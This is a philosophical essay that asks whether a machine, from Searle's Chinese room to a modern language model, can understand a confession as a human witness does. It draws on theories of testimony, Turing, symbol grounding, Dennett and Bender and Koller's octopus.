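# Whether a machine can understand confession, accusation and grief as a witness does

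## Testimony, witness, guilt and understanding: the terms of the question

In philosophy, testimony is what one person tells another and asks them to believe on the speaker's word. Courts reserve the term for sworn statements, but philosophers also apply it to a stranger's directions to a hotel. Most of what anyone knows about history or other people's lives comes from testimony. Confessions, accusations and expressions of grief are also testimony, but the speaker usually wants more than belief. A man who confesses wants the hearer to do something about it, even if only to keep it secret. People now say such things to computer programs too. Whether a program can take them as testimony, or can only use them as input, depends on what a hearer of testimony has to do, and philosophers disagree about that even when the hearer is human.

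In an invented example, an adult tells a friend, "I told them where my brother was hiding." The speaker is confessing to having given the brother away, and is also accusing his pursuers, whom "them" refers to without naming. It is hard to imagine an adult saying this quietly across a table without grief, though the sentence doesn't say what happened to the brother. Very little of this is in the dictionary meaning of the words. A seven-year-old could say the same sentence after a game of hide-and-seek and would be admitting, at most, to spoiling the game. The friend has to recognise what the speaker is doing in saying the words, and philosophers of language call that recognition *uptake*.

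The sentence also reports an earlier telling. The pursuers heard where the brother was and, on the darkest reading, believed it and went there, so that telling succeeded as a transfer of information. The friend who hears the sentence now also receives information, but the speaker wants something from the friend that the pursuers never had to give.

### Evidence and telling

Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that believing a speaker differs from believing a statement. When someone tells you something, Moran argued, they freely and explicitly assume responsibility for its truth, and this gives you a reason to believe it that is essentially different in kind from ordinary evidence. A footprint in a flowerbed is ordinary evidence, since it shows that somebody stood there regardless of what that person wanted anyone to think. Philosophers call Moran's position an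 assurance view of testimony.

Moran started from the philosopher Paul Grice's 1957 analysis of meaning. On Grice's account, a speaker who tells you something has three intentions: that you come to believe it, that you recognise this first intention, and that your recognising it be part of your reason for believing. Peter Graham, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reconstructs what Moran changed when he developed the view in a later book, *The Exchange of Words* (2018). The hearer must now recognise not only that the speaker wants to produce a belief, but that the speaker is openly taking responsibility for its truth and giving the hearer a right to complain if it turns out false. On this account telling takes two people, because if the hearer misses what the speaker is doing, the speaker has only tried to tell them.

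Moran concluded that words cannot work on us as footprints do. A detective who learns that somebody left a footprint on purpose, to lead him to a certain conclusion, stops trusting it. Yet speakers always produce their words on purpose, often to bring a hearer to a conclusion, and hearers go on believing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. A fingerprint is evidence regardless of anyone's intentions, whereas nobody can assure you of something by accident. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Moran and Benjamin McMyler also argue that a hearer whom a speaker has misled may have a right of complaint against that speaker, and that only an assurance could create such a right.

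Edward Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) defends a closely related view. Hinchman argues that if a speaker tells you something false and it gets you into trouble, she is answerable for the trouble in a stronger sense than having caused it, because she addressed you and invited your trust.

The most useful comparison for confession comes from Faulkner (2021), in *The exchange of words*, a review of Moran's book. Even if a brain scan showed beyond doubt that a man was sorry, the person he wronged might still need him to say so, because in saying it he takes responsibility, and a scan can't do that for him. Faulkner adds that, on this view, a hearer who treats a telling as merely a set of clues undermines it as a telling. If that is right, a program that files the example sentence under "probable collaboration, high confidence" may have the facts right and still not have let the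 speaker tell it anything.

On the older and simpler rival view, testimony is one more kind of evidence, which a hearer uses as they would use smoke or a barometer reading. Philosophers usually trace this view to David Hume. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes him as saying that there is "no species of reasoning more common" than reasoning from what other people report. The word "reasoning" matters because, on this view, the hearer infers that the report is true. If a friend says he has a new puppy, and he is usually right about such things, the hearer concludes that he has one. Reductionists think that all justified belief in testimony comes down to inferences of this sort, together with perception and memory. Reliabilists, who hold a related theory, look only at whether the processes that produced the friend's remark and the hearer's belief tend to yield truths, and not at the hearer's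 evidence.

A defender of machine understanding has reason to prefer these reductionist theories. A program can register that a speaker said something, track how often speakers of that kind have been right, and adjust its estimates. The reductionist's inference does not depend on whom the speaker was addressing or on whether the hearer can be owed the truth. If hearing testimony is a matter of reading signs skillfully, then a machine's chances of doing it depend on its accuracy, which engineers can measure and improve.

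The assurance view also has problems. Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection concerns an eavesdropper. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of you noticing her. She knows as much about your friend as you do and judges what people say equally well. Your friend assured only you, yet it is hard to see how your belief is any better founded than hers. Moran, as Graham reads him, concedes most of this and holds that addressee and overhearer get the same reason to believe, but only the addressee gets the right to complain. Similarly, every driver can count on others to keep roughly to the speed limit, although only the police may enforce it.

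A second objection is that three-year-olds learn things from what their parents say, although Hinchman's definition of telling requires a hearer to recognise intentions about intentions. The developmental research that the encyclopedia reports puts that ability at around five or six years old. Graham objects to the footprint argument. We suspect a deliberately placed sign when we imagine someone planting it to mislead us, but people also leave signs for our benefit, and knowing that somebody built a cairn to show the way does not make a walker distrust it. He grants that people sometimes assure one another in Moran's sense, but doubts that telling is always or basically assurance of this kind.

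These objections seriously weaken the assurance view as a theory of how hearers come to know things, but they do much less damage to it as a description of confession. If Evelyn overhears the example sentence through a thin wall, she learns whatever the friend at the table learns. But the speaker has not confessed to her or asked anything of her, and probably would not want her to hear. Being addressed may not matter when the subject is ice cream, but it is most of what the speaker wants when the subject is a betrayed brother. One can therefore agree with Hume about knowledge and still think that a confession needs an addressee. A defender of the machine then has to show that it can be more than an attentive eavesdropper.

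### Who counts as a witness

An eyewitness was present at an event and can report it. A secondary witness was not present, but receives an eyewitness's account and takes on a duty to it. Writers on Holocaust survivors have worked out this duty in the most detail. The speaker of the example sentence is an eyewitness to the betrayal, but perhaps not to what followed from it. The friend across the table can only be a secondary witness to either, as can any program to which the speaker might type the same words.

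Avishai Margalit, in *The Ethics of Memory* (2002), describes a more demanding kind of witness, the moral witness. He begins with the poet Anna Akhmatova, who spent seventeen months queuing outside a Leningrad prison during Stalin's terror. When a woman in the queue asked in a whisper whether she could describe this, Akhmatova said that she could. For Margalit, a moral witness knows at first hand the suffering that an evil regime inflicts, so surviving an earthquake is not enough. The clearest cases are people who suffered themselves, but an observer at personal risk can also qualify, such as a nun in Istanbul who watched the massacre of Armenians from her window and set out to tell the world. The witness must also have a moral purpose. The war correspondent Curzio Malaparte travelled with the Nazi side, ran risks to keep his diary and wrote powerfully about atrocities, but Margalit does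 not count him as a moral witness because he seems more amused than disturbed by what he saw. Finally, the witness soberly hopes that a moral community somewhere, now or in the future, will listen, even if that community is only the witness's own future self. Margalit compares a chronicler who records everything accurately to a seismograph, which cannot convey what being in an earthquake is like.

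Confession is a borderline case in this account. Margalit sees no reason in principle to exclude it, but his standard case is an encounter with evil outside oneself, and a confession concerns evil within. The example sentence involves both kinds of evil. Margalit also allows, with evident discomfort, that someone who betrayed fellow victims to survive and testify could still be a moral witness, so the speaker's guilt would not determine whether they are one either.

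Margalit is stricter about people who were not there. The novelist Franz Werfel met Armenian refugees in Damascus in 1929, heard their accounts, and wrote *The Forty Days of Musa Dagh* about what they had gone through. Margalit admires the book but says Werfel "is no witness", since he knew of the massacre only by description. Even later persecution by the Nazis, Margalit adds, would not have made Werfel a witness to what happened to the Armenians. By this standard a machine that takes in survivors' accounts is not a witness, but neither is a human being who does the same, so the standard does not separate them. The role of listener remains open to both. Margalit writes that he often believes *in* a witness before he believes *that* what she says is true, and that changing his mind about her has as much to do with loyalty as with evidence. This view is close to Moran's, and it asks a would-be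 secondary witness to believe in the person who testifies, which Werfel could do and a seismograph could not.

### Guilt, remorse and two kinds of moral testimony

"Guilt" can mean a fact or a feeling, and a person can easily have one without the other. If the pursuers tortured the speaker for two days, many people would say that the speaker is not guilty, or much less so, but the feeling of guilt may still be crushing. A speaker who sold the address and has slept well ever since is guilty without feeling it.

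Remorse is narrower than the feeling of guilt. It is a pained recognition of what one's wrong meant for the person one wronged, and the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita made it central to his ethics. A speaker can feel guilty mainly about having become an informer, or about what the neighbours will say, while a remorseful speaker thinks about the brother. Margalit's discussion of Jean-Jacques Rousseau illustrates the difference. Rousseau admitted in his *Confessions* that he had handed over his five children to an orphanage. Margalit thinks the admission took courage, but Rousseau kept making allowances for himself, and the result sounds to Margalit more like a defence than repentance.

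The distinction matters for machines because some of these things are far easier to record than others. A file can record guilt as fact by listing a name, a date and an act. The feeling of guilt leaves traces in a speaker's words and voice, which software can detect with varying success. But to tell remorse from fear of exposure, a listener needs some idea of what the brother was to the speaker and what it would be to lose him in this way. The two sides dispute whether that idea has to come from experience or whether enough reading could supply it.

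The phrase "moral testimony" also has two senses. Philosophers commonly use it in a narrow sense, to mean being told what is right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a friend's word that the taco truck is open with a friend's word that eating carne asada is wrong. The first plainly can justify belief, but many people feel that they ought to see the reasons for the second themselves. The worry with this narrow sense is whether a hearer may defer to someone else's moral judgement. In the broad sense, which is the relevant one for confession and mourning, moral testimony is a person's account of a wrong that they did, suffered or mourn. The speaker of the example sentence gives this kind of testimony and does not tell anyone what is right or wrong. Here the facts may be clear from the start, and the worry is whether the hearer has taken them in properly.

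### What "only processes data" assumes

People who doubt that a machine could understand such an account often say that it only processes data. Understanding this claim requires the term *intentionality*, which in philosophy means the property of being about something and has no special connection to doing things on purpose. Beliefs, sentences and maps all have this property.

Philosophers often divide intentionality, or aboutness, into two sorts. The example sentence, printed on a page, has *derived* intentionality because it is about a brother only if readers of English interpret it that way. The speaker's memory of the brother seems to have *original* intentionality because it is about him whether or not anyone interprets it. John Searle's Chinese-room argument relies on this difference to deny that a computer understands anything just by running a program. Others have doubted that the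 difference is so fundamental. Daniel Dennett argued that human intentionality is itself derived, since natural selection built brains to serve ends that no brain chose. On that view, people and machines differ more in who or what designed them than in the kind of meaning they have.

The argument in "only processes data" depends on the word "only". When the friend across the table hears the sentence, pressure waves move the eardrum, cells in the inner ear turn the movement into electrical signals, and billions of neurons pass signals on. A physiologist could describe the whole event in those terms without leaving out anything physical. The friend still understands the sentence, and may weep, so a complete description in terms of signals does not rule out understanding.

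The comparison with the brain shows that processing data does not rule out understanding, but it gives no reason to think that processing data is enough for understanding, since thermostats process signals too. A sceptic who still holds that the program does not understand has to say what the friend, or the friend's brain, has that the program lacks. It might be original intentionality, felt experience, or a place among the people whom others hold to account. These are separate proposals, and a machine might lack one of these things but have another.

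### Four candidate conditions

A hearer might have to meet four conditions to understand "I told them where my brother was hiding" as a witness does, though none of them is an established requirement.

The least controversial requirement is that the hearer grasps the content: the speaker disclosed the brother's whereabouts to people from whom he was hiding. Anyone who misses this has understood nothing. The dispute is over whether drawing the right inferences and answering questions correctly is enough for grasping the content, or whether the hearer's own states must be about the brother in the original sense.

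Another candidate condition is that the hearer takes the words as told by a person. In Faulkner's example, the hissing and crackling of a fire happens to sound like "the rain has stopped". Nobody takes this for testimony, even if the rain has stopped. Nor does anyone take the example sentence for testimony when a student reads it aloud to practise pronunciation. To meet this condition, a hearer has to distinguish such cases from real testimony and, on Moran's view, also accept the speaker's word as something the speaker stands behind.

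Another question is whether a hearer can grasp the gravity of the wrong. Margalit borrows an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on human sacrifice. We come to see why the ritual is sinister through a description that lets us connect what the victims went through with our own, much smaller, experience, rather than by counting the dead. If understanding a grave wrong works like that, a hearer with no experience at all has nothing to make the connection with. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what causes them and what they cause, will reply that a hearer who reliably treats the betrayal of a brother differently from a spoiled game, and responds fittingly to each, grasps the gravity in every way anyone could check.

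The last candidate is answerability for having heard. If the friend repeats the confession at a dinner party, the speaker and others can reproach the friend for it. Philosophers who write about machines and testimony have mostly asked whether a machine can *give* testimony, and a machine's lack of answerability is one of their main reasons for saying no. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three assumptions behind this view, namely that conversational programs have no intentions, cannot be assessed as responsible agents, and cannot be objects of trust. He quotes Sanford Goldberg's observation that when a computer yields false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer. Much the same seems to hold for a program that leaks a confession. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony",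 for what such programs produce, so that people can analyse it without crediting the program with human agency. Someone could propose a matching category for what programs hear, but it might not comfort a grieving speaker much.

A sceptic may hold that a witness's understanding needs all four conditions. A functionalist may hold that grasping the content is enough, or that grasping it as a person's word is enough, and that gravity and answerability are part of being a good listener rather than part of understanding. Human listeners pose a problem for the sceptic. A tired, distracted desk sergeant who takes down a confession grasps the content and knows that a person is telling him something, but he doesn't feel its gravity. A six-year-old who hears the same confession may feel that something terrible has happened, but nobody would hold the child responsible for repeating it. If all four conditions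 are strict requirements, neither of them has understood as a witness does, and nor have many ordinary listeners.

The sceptic can fairly reply that people blame the sergeant for his inattention and expect the child to grow into someone they could blame, while nobody blames a tape recorder. But the argument then rests mostly on answerability. Of the four conditions, answerability depends least on what goes on inside the hearer, because people decide partly by law and custom whom to hold to account.

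## A confession in Searle's Chinese room

The dispute about machines and grief is almost as old as the electronic computer. On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at the University of Manchester, gave a lecture in London called "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He also said that no mechanism could feel grief when its valves (glass tubes that often failed in early computers) burned out. It could at most signal grief artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

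Gonçalves (2024) reports in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* that Alan Turing, who also worked at Manchester, read Jefferson's lecture and marked a passage about Descartes's parrot, which repeats what people have taught it and never uses words to express its own thoughts. Gonçalves argues that the lecture prompted the design of Turing's test. In the best-known version, an interrogator exchanges messages with a hidden machine and a hidden human being and tries to work out which is which.

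Turing (1950) quoted Jefferson's objection in full and replied that, taken to the extreme, it would mean that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know a man thinks is to be that man. Two people could each go on believing that he thinks and the other does not. Instead of arguing about this forever, Turing wrote, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He added that an oral examination is an ordinary way to find out whether somebody has understood something or learned it like a parrot. In his example, an examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine, which Turing happens to label "Witness", answers that it wouldn't scan.

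An examiner could test a program on "I told them where my brother was hiding" in the same way, asking who "them" might be and whether it would matter if the brother was five years old and behind a sofa. If the program handled such questions well for half an hour, it would be hard to claim that it was only repeating words without understanding them.

Turing's reply works against anyone who demands certainty about another's feelings before crediting them with any. It is weaker against Jefferson's requirement that felt emotion cause the sonnet, because a sonnet may or may not meet that requirement regardless of whether anyone can check. Turing did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he thought nobody had to solve the mystery to answer his own question. That may be fair for a sonnet, but a person who has just told a friend about the brother may care a good deal whether the friend is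 sorry or only showing the signs of it.

### The sentence goes into the room

Thirty years later, Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argued against a bolder claim than Turing's. He called it strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He accepted weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so, because Schank's group had given it general information about restaurants.

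Searle asks what it would be like to do what such a program does, and imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and is not sure he could tell written Chinese from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it to the first. A third batch comes with more English rules for handing back certain symbols. He identifies every symbol by its shape alone. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call the symbols he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

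After a while Searle becomes so quick, and the programmers write such good rules, that his answers match those of a native Chinese speaker. He also answers questions about stories in English, as any English speaker would, and a reader outside finds both sets of answers equally good. Searle understands the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones, and he argues that a computer running the same program has nothing more than he has when he answers in Chinese.

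Suppose that someone passes in the example sentence in Chinese. Everyday Chinese has different words for an older and a younger brother, so the writer has had to choose, and has written "younger". The man in the room matches the shapes against his rules and copies out a reply that means "How old was he?" A good listener might have asked the same. Outside, the writer reads the reply and starts to cry. The man puts the slip on a pile and waits for the next one. He does not know that anyone has confessed, or that there was a brother. He would probably have stopped working if the slip had been in English, so coldness does not explain his failure.

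The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes Searle in a footnote for choosing Chinese as the unintelligible language, which it says shows a strong Western bias. The criticism is fair, but it does not refute Searle's argument, because a Chinese speaker who knew no English could sort English slips with just as little understanding.

### The premises and the replies

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

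1. Programs are formal. A program picks out symbols by their shape and rearranges them by rule.
2. Minds have content. A belief that the brother is in the attic is about the brother and the attic, and it has no particular shape, since many different sentences can express it.
3. Form does not suffice for content. Someone can follow every rule for handling symbols and still not know what they are about.
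4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding anything.

The first two premises are hard to deny if taken at face value, and the room is meant to support the third. Searle had presented the example to several AI researchers, and he listed their replies by where he had heard them.

Searle heard the *systems reply* at Berkeley. It is an objection to the support for premise 3. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. Everything in the system would then be in him, and he still would not understand Chinese, so the system would not either.

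The last step does not follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's liver may weigh a kilo and a half, for example, although the man does not. The two sides dispute whether understanding could be such a property. Searle adds that the Chinese-handling part of the man knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". That is all the *man* knows about the Chinese, but the Berkeley researchers were making a claim about the system. Searle accuses them of begging the question, but they could also accuse him of it.

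Searle's other answer is that if a program with the right input and output were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand too, because digestion can be described as information processing. But anyone who talked to a stomach about a lost brother would have to make up its replies. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) draws the more modest lesson that Searle has set the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when the symbol manipulator inside it does not. That is reasonable, because Searle has not shown that the system fails to understand, and the Berkeley reply gives no positive reason to think that it understands.

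In the outdoor version, the man stands face to face with the speaker during the confession. He sees the tears and guesses that the slip concerned something terrible, but he cannot tell whether the speaker has lost a brother or betrayed one. He made his guess from the speaker's face, as he might with a stranger weeping on a train, and the memorised program did not help him.

Defenders of the *robot reply*, which came from Yale, do not dispute premise 3, but they deny that premise 1 describes the whole machine. They argue that if engineers put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols will have causal links to the things they stand for. Searle points out that this concedes his main point, since a camera is not part of a program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the arms,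 but he knows neither fact and goes on matching shapes. To him, the camera's input is "just more Chinese", a phrase quoted in *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025). This defeats the robot reply as a defence of strong AI, but it does not prove that no robot could understand, because the causal links might matter whether or not the man inside knows about them.

Researchers at Berkeley and M.I.T. offered the *brain simulator reply*, which directly attacks premise 3. Suppose the program reproduces, synapse by synapse, the nerve firings of a Chinese speaker reading the story. If that form is not enough for content, it is hard to say what more the speaker's own brain has. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and shuts valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Chinese answers come out, but neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese.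 The simulation, he says, copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's causal power to produce mental states, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

But understanding may be more like arithmetic than like rain. A computer that simulates adding two numbers has added them, and Searle grants that his desk adding machine can calculate. He thinks understanding depends on the biology of the brain much as milk depends on the biology of lactation, although he allows that a different chemistry might also produce understanding. Anyone can check whether milk has been produced, but Searle does not say which of the brain's causal powers matter for understanding or how to test a machine for them. His answer therefore shows at most that a perfect simulation *might* understand nothing.

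The *other minds reply*, again from Yale, repeats Turing's point. We judge that other people understand Chinese by how they behave, so we ought to judge that a computer understands it if it behaves equally well. The reply questions our right to apply premise 2 to other people but not to the machine, without attacking any premise. Searle answers that he is asking what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them.

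That answer works as far as it goes, because behaviour can be evidence of understanding without being what understanding is. Searle also has a reason beyond politeness for treating people differently. He says we credit dogs and monkeys with minds partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. Both reasons apply to the friend across the table. But Searle accepts that Martians with very different brains might also understand things. If a machine made of unfamiliar material really had understood the confession, his account would give the speaker no way to find out.

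### Grounding the word "brother"

The psychologist Stevan Harnad turned Searle's negative argument into a research problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. The entry for the word meaning "younger brother" contains only more Chinese words, and so do the entries for those words.

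*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) calls this a merry-go-round and notes that Harnad, unlike Searle, was hopeful about finding a way off it. Harnad proposed building symbols up from representations that are not themselves symbols, such as ones that resemble what the senses take in, so that the word "cat" would connect to the sight of cats. He has since applied the same standard to chatbots, arguing in *Language Writ Large* (2024) that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding.

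William Rapaport doubted that grounding gets anyone out of the circle of words defined by other words. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports his objection that grounding links an inner representation of the word only to an inner representation of the thing. Grounding may therefore only widen the circle, and trying to ground "cat" in the outside world would be as futile as trying to add a real cat to every dictionary. If Rapaport is right, humans are in the circle too, and grounding is a poor way to tell them apart from machines.

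The example sentence is harder to ground than "cat". A camera can show a robot a boy behind a door, but not that he is the speaker's brother or that the people looking for him mean him harm. Children learn such things by having brothers and sisters, keeping secrets and finding out what happens when somebody tells. *Agentic Large Language Models* broadens Harnad's requirement so that symbols must at some point connect to the physical *or social* world. The social connection matters more for the vocabulary of confession, because a robot with only physical experience might have grounded the word "door" and little else in the story.

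### Dennett and the missing further fact

Searle and Harnad both assume that there is a fact about whether words mean anything to the system that handles them. Daniel Dennett questioned this. In *True Believers*, he describes two ways of thinking about whether someone has a certain belief. The question might be like asking whether the person has a virus, which is an inner matter of fact that observers can get right or wrong. Or it might be like asking whether the person has talent or style, where the answer depends partly on what interests the person asking.

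Dennett's view combines elements of both. He held that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can reliably predict by taking the *intentional stance*. They treat the thing as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People take a simpler *design stance* towards an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at seven because it was made to do that. According to *Dennett’s Ark* in the London Review of Books, Dennett thought we use the intentional stance because it gives the right predictions and no other stance would do so well.

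Dennett regarded the patterns that the intentional stance picks out as real. Lancaster University's course page *The intentional stance* quotes part of his example of a Martian who can trace physical events in complete detail but has no notion of belief. An Earthling overhears one side of a telephone call and predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying a husband, his boss and a bottle of wine. When it does, the Martian is amazed, because physics alone did not reveal the real pattern in these events.

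A person outside the Chinese room could take the same stance. They assume that whatever is inside has understood that somebody betrayed a brother, so they expect it not to make a joke, perhaps to ask whether the brother lived, and to see the connection when the speaker mentions a funeral a week later. If these predictions keep coming true, then on Dennett's view there is no further fact about whether the room understands. For Dennett, the man's ignorance matters no more than the ignorance of a single nerve cell. This view rejects premise 2 as Searle means it, because Searle treats content as something that could be absent while everything else stayed the same.

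In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's sketch of a position he saw emerging among philosophers of mind, that strictly speaking "there are no such things as beliefs", although we can't do without talking about them. On that position, the friend across the table understands the confession in no deeper sense than a sufficiently predictable room does. Searle had already objected that if having a mind depended on the observer, anyone could treat hurricanes as having minds and people as having none. Dennett can answer this, because treating a hurricane as an agent predicts nothing that a weather forecast doesn't predict better. The speaker's own memory of the brother is a harder case for him, because it seems to have original intentionality.

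### A promise from the room

Suppose the next slip means "Please don't tell anyone", and the man follows the rules and produces the Chinese for "I won't". The speaker has what looks like a promise, but the man has not made one, because he doesn't know there is a secret. It isn't obvious that anyone else has made one either.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, considers this kind of case for language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. He starts from the claim that only an agent who can make commitments can be morally responsible. A person who deceives somebody has committed to a course of action and can answer for it, but a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has not. Keshet argues that commitment requires intrinsic intentionality, also called original intentionality, and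 the capacity to take an action as one's own. He thinks that, for the purposes of responsibility, free will is just this kind of agency. He concludes that language models have neither the intentionality nor the capacity, so responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

Keshet illustrates the point about intentionality with a thermometer. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is malfunctioning, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is *mistaken*. The sampling in his title is the last step in producing each word. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word and then usually draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. Keshet argues that this randomness makes an output unpredictable but doesn't make the draw a choice or give the output an author. He says the same of newer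 models that write out intermediate steps or compare several candidate answers first, because they still select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score rather than by recognising reasons. On his account, a model that writes "I won't tell anyone" has produced the words of a promise but hasn't committed itself to anything.

Keshet is right that a random draw is not a decision, but a system that uses randomness could still have agency for some other reason. An operator can also switch the randomness off by having the model always output the most likely word. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that models lack intrinsic intentionality. Keshet relies largely on Searle and Harnad for that claim, so his argument has the same gaps as theirs. He adds that training rewards statistical prediction and not a grasp of meaning. Natural selection did not reward a grasp of meaning as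 such either, and it still produced people who understand each other. He replies to Dennett that the intentional stance helps us predict a system but doesn't make its states meaningful for the system. Dennett denies that there is any such further fact about meaning.

The other half of Keshet's case, about taking actions as one's own, is more promising. He describes a model that cannot reconcile its statement in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises with the justification it produces in another for breaking them. People contradict themselves too, but we can confront them with what they said before and expect them to accept it as their own. Even if the Chinese room argument fails and a model's words have content, the model may have no lasting point of view from which a promise made on Monday binds it on Tuesday.

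### What would follow for testimony

If Searle's argument succeeds, the room fails all four conditions. It hasn't grasped that the speaker gave the brother away. Because it doesn't know what the person is saying, it can't take the sentence as something a person is telling it, or grasp how grave the wrong is. Nor could anyone fairly blame it for mishandling a confession it never understood, any more than they could blame the man for leaving the slip on a bus.

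The conclusion would still apply only to things that are supposed to understand just by running a program. Searle thought that brains are machines that think, and he said that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too. His argument gives no reason to doubt that such a machine could understand a confession.

If Searle's argument fails, a program may be able to understand the words of a confession, as an eavesdropper can. That would leave open whether it could take the words as addressed to it, grasp the gravity of the betrayal or answer for having heard of it. The people outside Searle's room hand in a story and some questions about it, and they want only correct answers. They are not telling the room anything on their own account. Even if Schank's program did understand the story of the burned hamburger, it understood it as a reader does, since nobody had confided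 in it.

The question of feeling might also remain undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that someone who rejects Searle's link between understanding and consciousness can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness. Such a program would know what the speaker had done to the brother and feel nothing about it, so Jefferson's objection would still apply to a machine that had passed Turing's examination.

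Settling the question of content before that of answerability raises a further difficulty. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom accountability and commitment are part of what gives words their meaning. On that view, a hearer whom nobody can hold to anything has not fully grasped the sentence. Someone who had answered Searle would still have to show that the room could owe the speaker something, such as silence, before claiming that it understood the confession.

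## A confession typed to a language model

The man in Searle's room follows rules that programmers wrote. To make a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, developers instead set up a very large mathematical function and let software adjust it until it predicts text well. When someone types "I told them where my brother was hiding" into a chatbot, the model processes the words in a way that nobody designed in detail and that researchers are still working out.

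### From the sentence to a reply

The program first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The example sentence probably becomes nine tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. The program then replaces each token with a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. At this stage "brother" has the same vector whether it appears in a confession or on a birthday card.

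The vectors pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets the vector at each position take in information from earlier positions, and further arithmetic transforms the result. "Brother" takes in something from "my" and "told", and "hiding" takes in something from all the words before it. Information flows only forwards in most chatbots, so later words can't change the vector for "told". The vectors can't combine the telling, the brother and the hiding place into a disclosure until they reach "hiding".

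The chat software adds a marker after the sentence to open the chatbot's turn. The program computes the probabilities for the first token of the reply from the vector at that last position, then repeats the calculation for each later token.

The numbers in the model come from training. *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) describes one round of it. Software gives the model a stretch of text, has it calculate probabilities for the next token, compares them with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers so that the model would have given that token a higher probability. After enough rounds over a huge body of writing, the model can continue the example sentence as a novel or a court transcript might. Developers then train it further to write what a helpful assistant would write. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew,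 Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares the result to an author writing a character. Because of this later training, the chatbot is likely to produce something like "I'm so sorry. Do you want to tell me what happened?" rather than the next line of a war story.

The model's numerical weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so the confession does not change the model unless the company later trains on the conversation. Anything the chatbot retains about the brother is in the text of the exchange or in notes and logs that the company keeps. A friend who heard the confession may remember it years later when somebody mentions the brother, even without wanting to.

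The description "it only predicts the next word" tells us little about understanding because it names the model's task without explaining how the model performs it. Distinguishing a betrayed brother from one who lost at hide-and-seek helps a model predict what a kind listener would write, and training may have produced a way to tell them apart. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly argue that a model that represents frustration will better predict what customers write, because frustrated customers write differently from satisfied ones. Whether such representations amount to understanding is a further question, which people were arguing about before chatbots became popular.

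### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, so understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. On their account, a model trained only on text is given expressions but not intents, so it has nothing from which to learn how the two are paired.

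In Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's famous thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually poses as one of the two. It can handle small talk. Then a bear attacks the person at the other end, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

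The octopus could probably go undetected for longer when replying to a confession than when asked for help against a bear. "I'm so sorry" suits most confessions, and no emergency follows to expose the octopus's lack of understanding. A speaker who only wanted to say the confession to someone might never find out that the octopus hadn't understood it.

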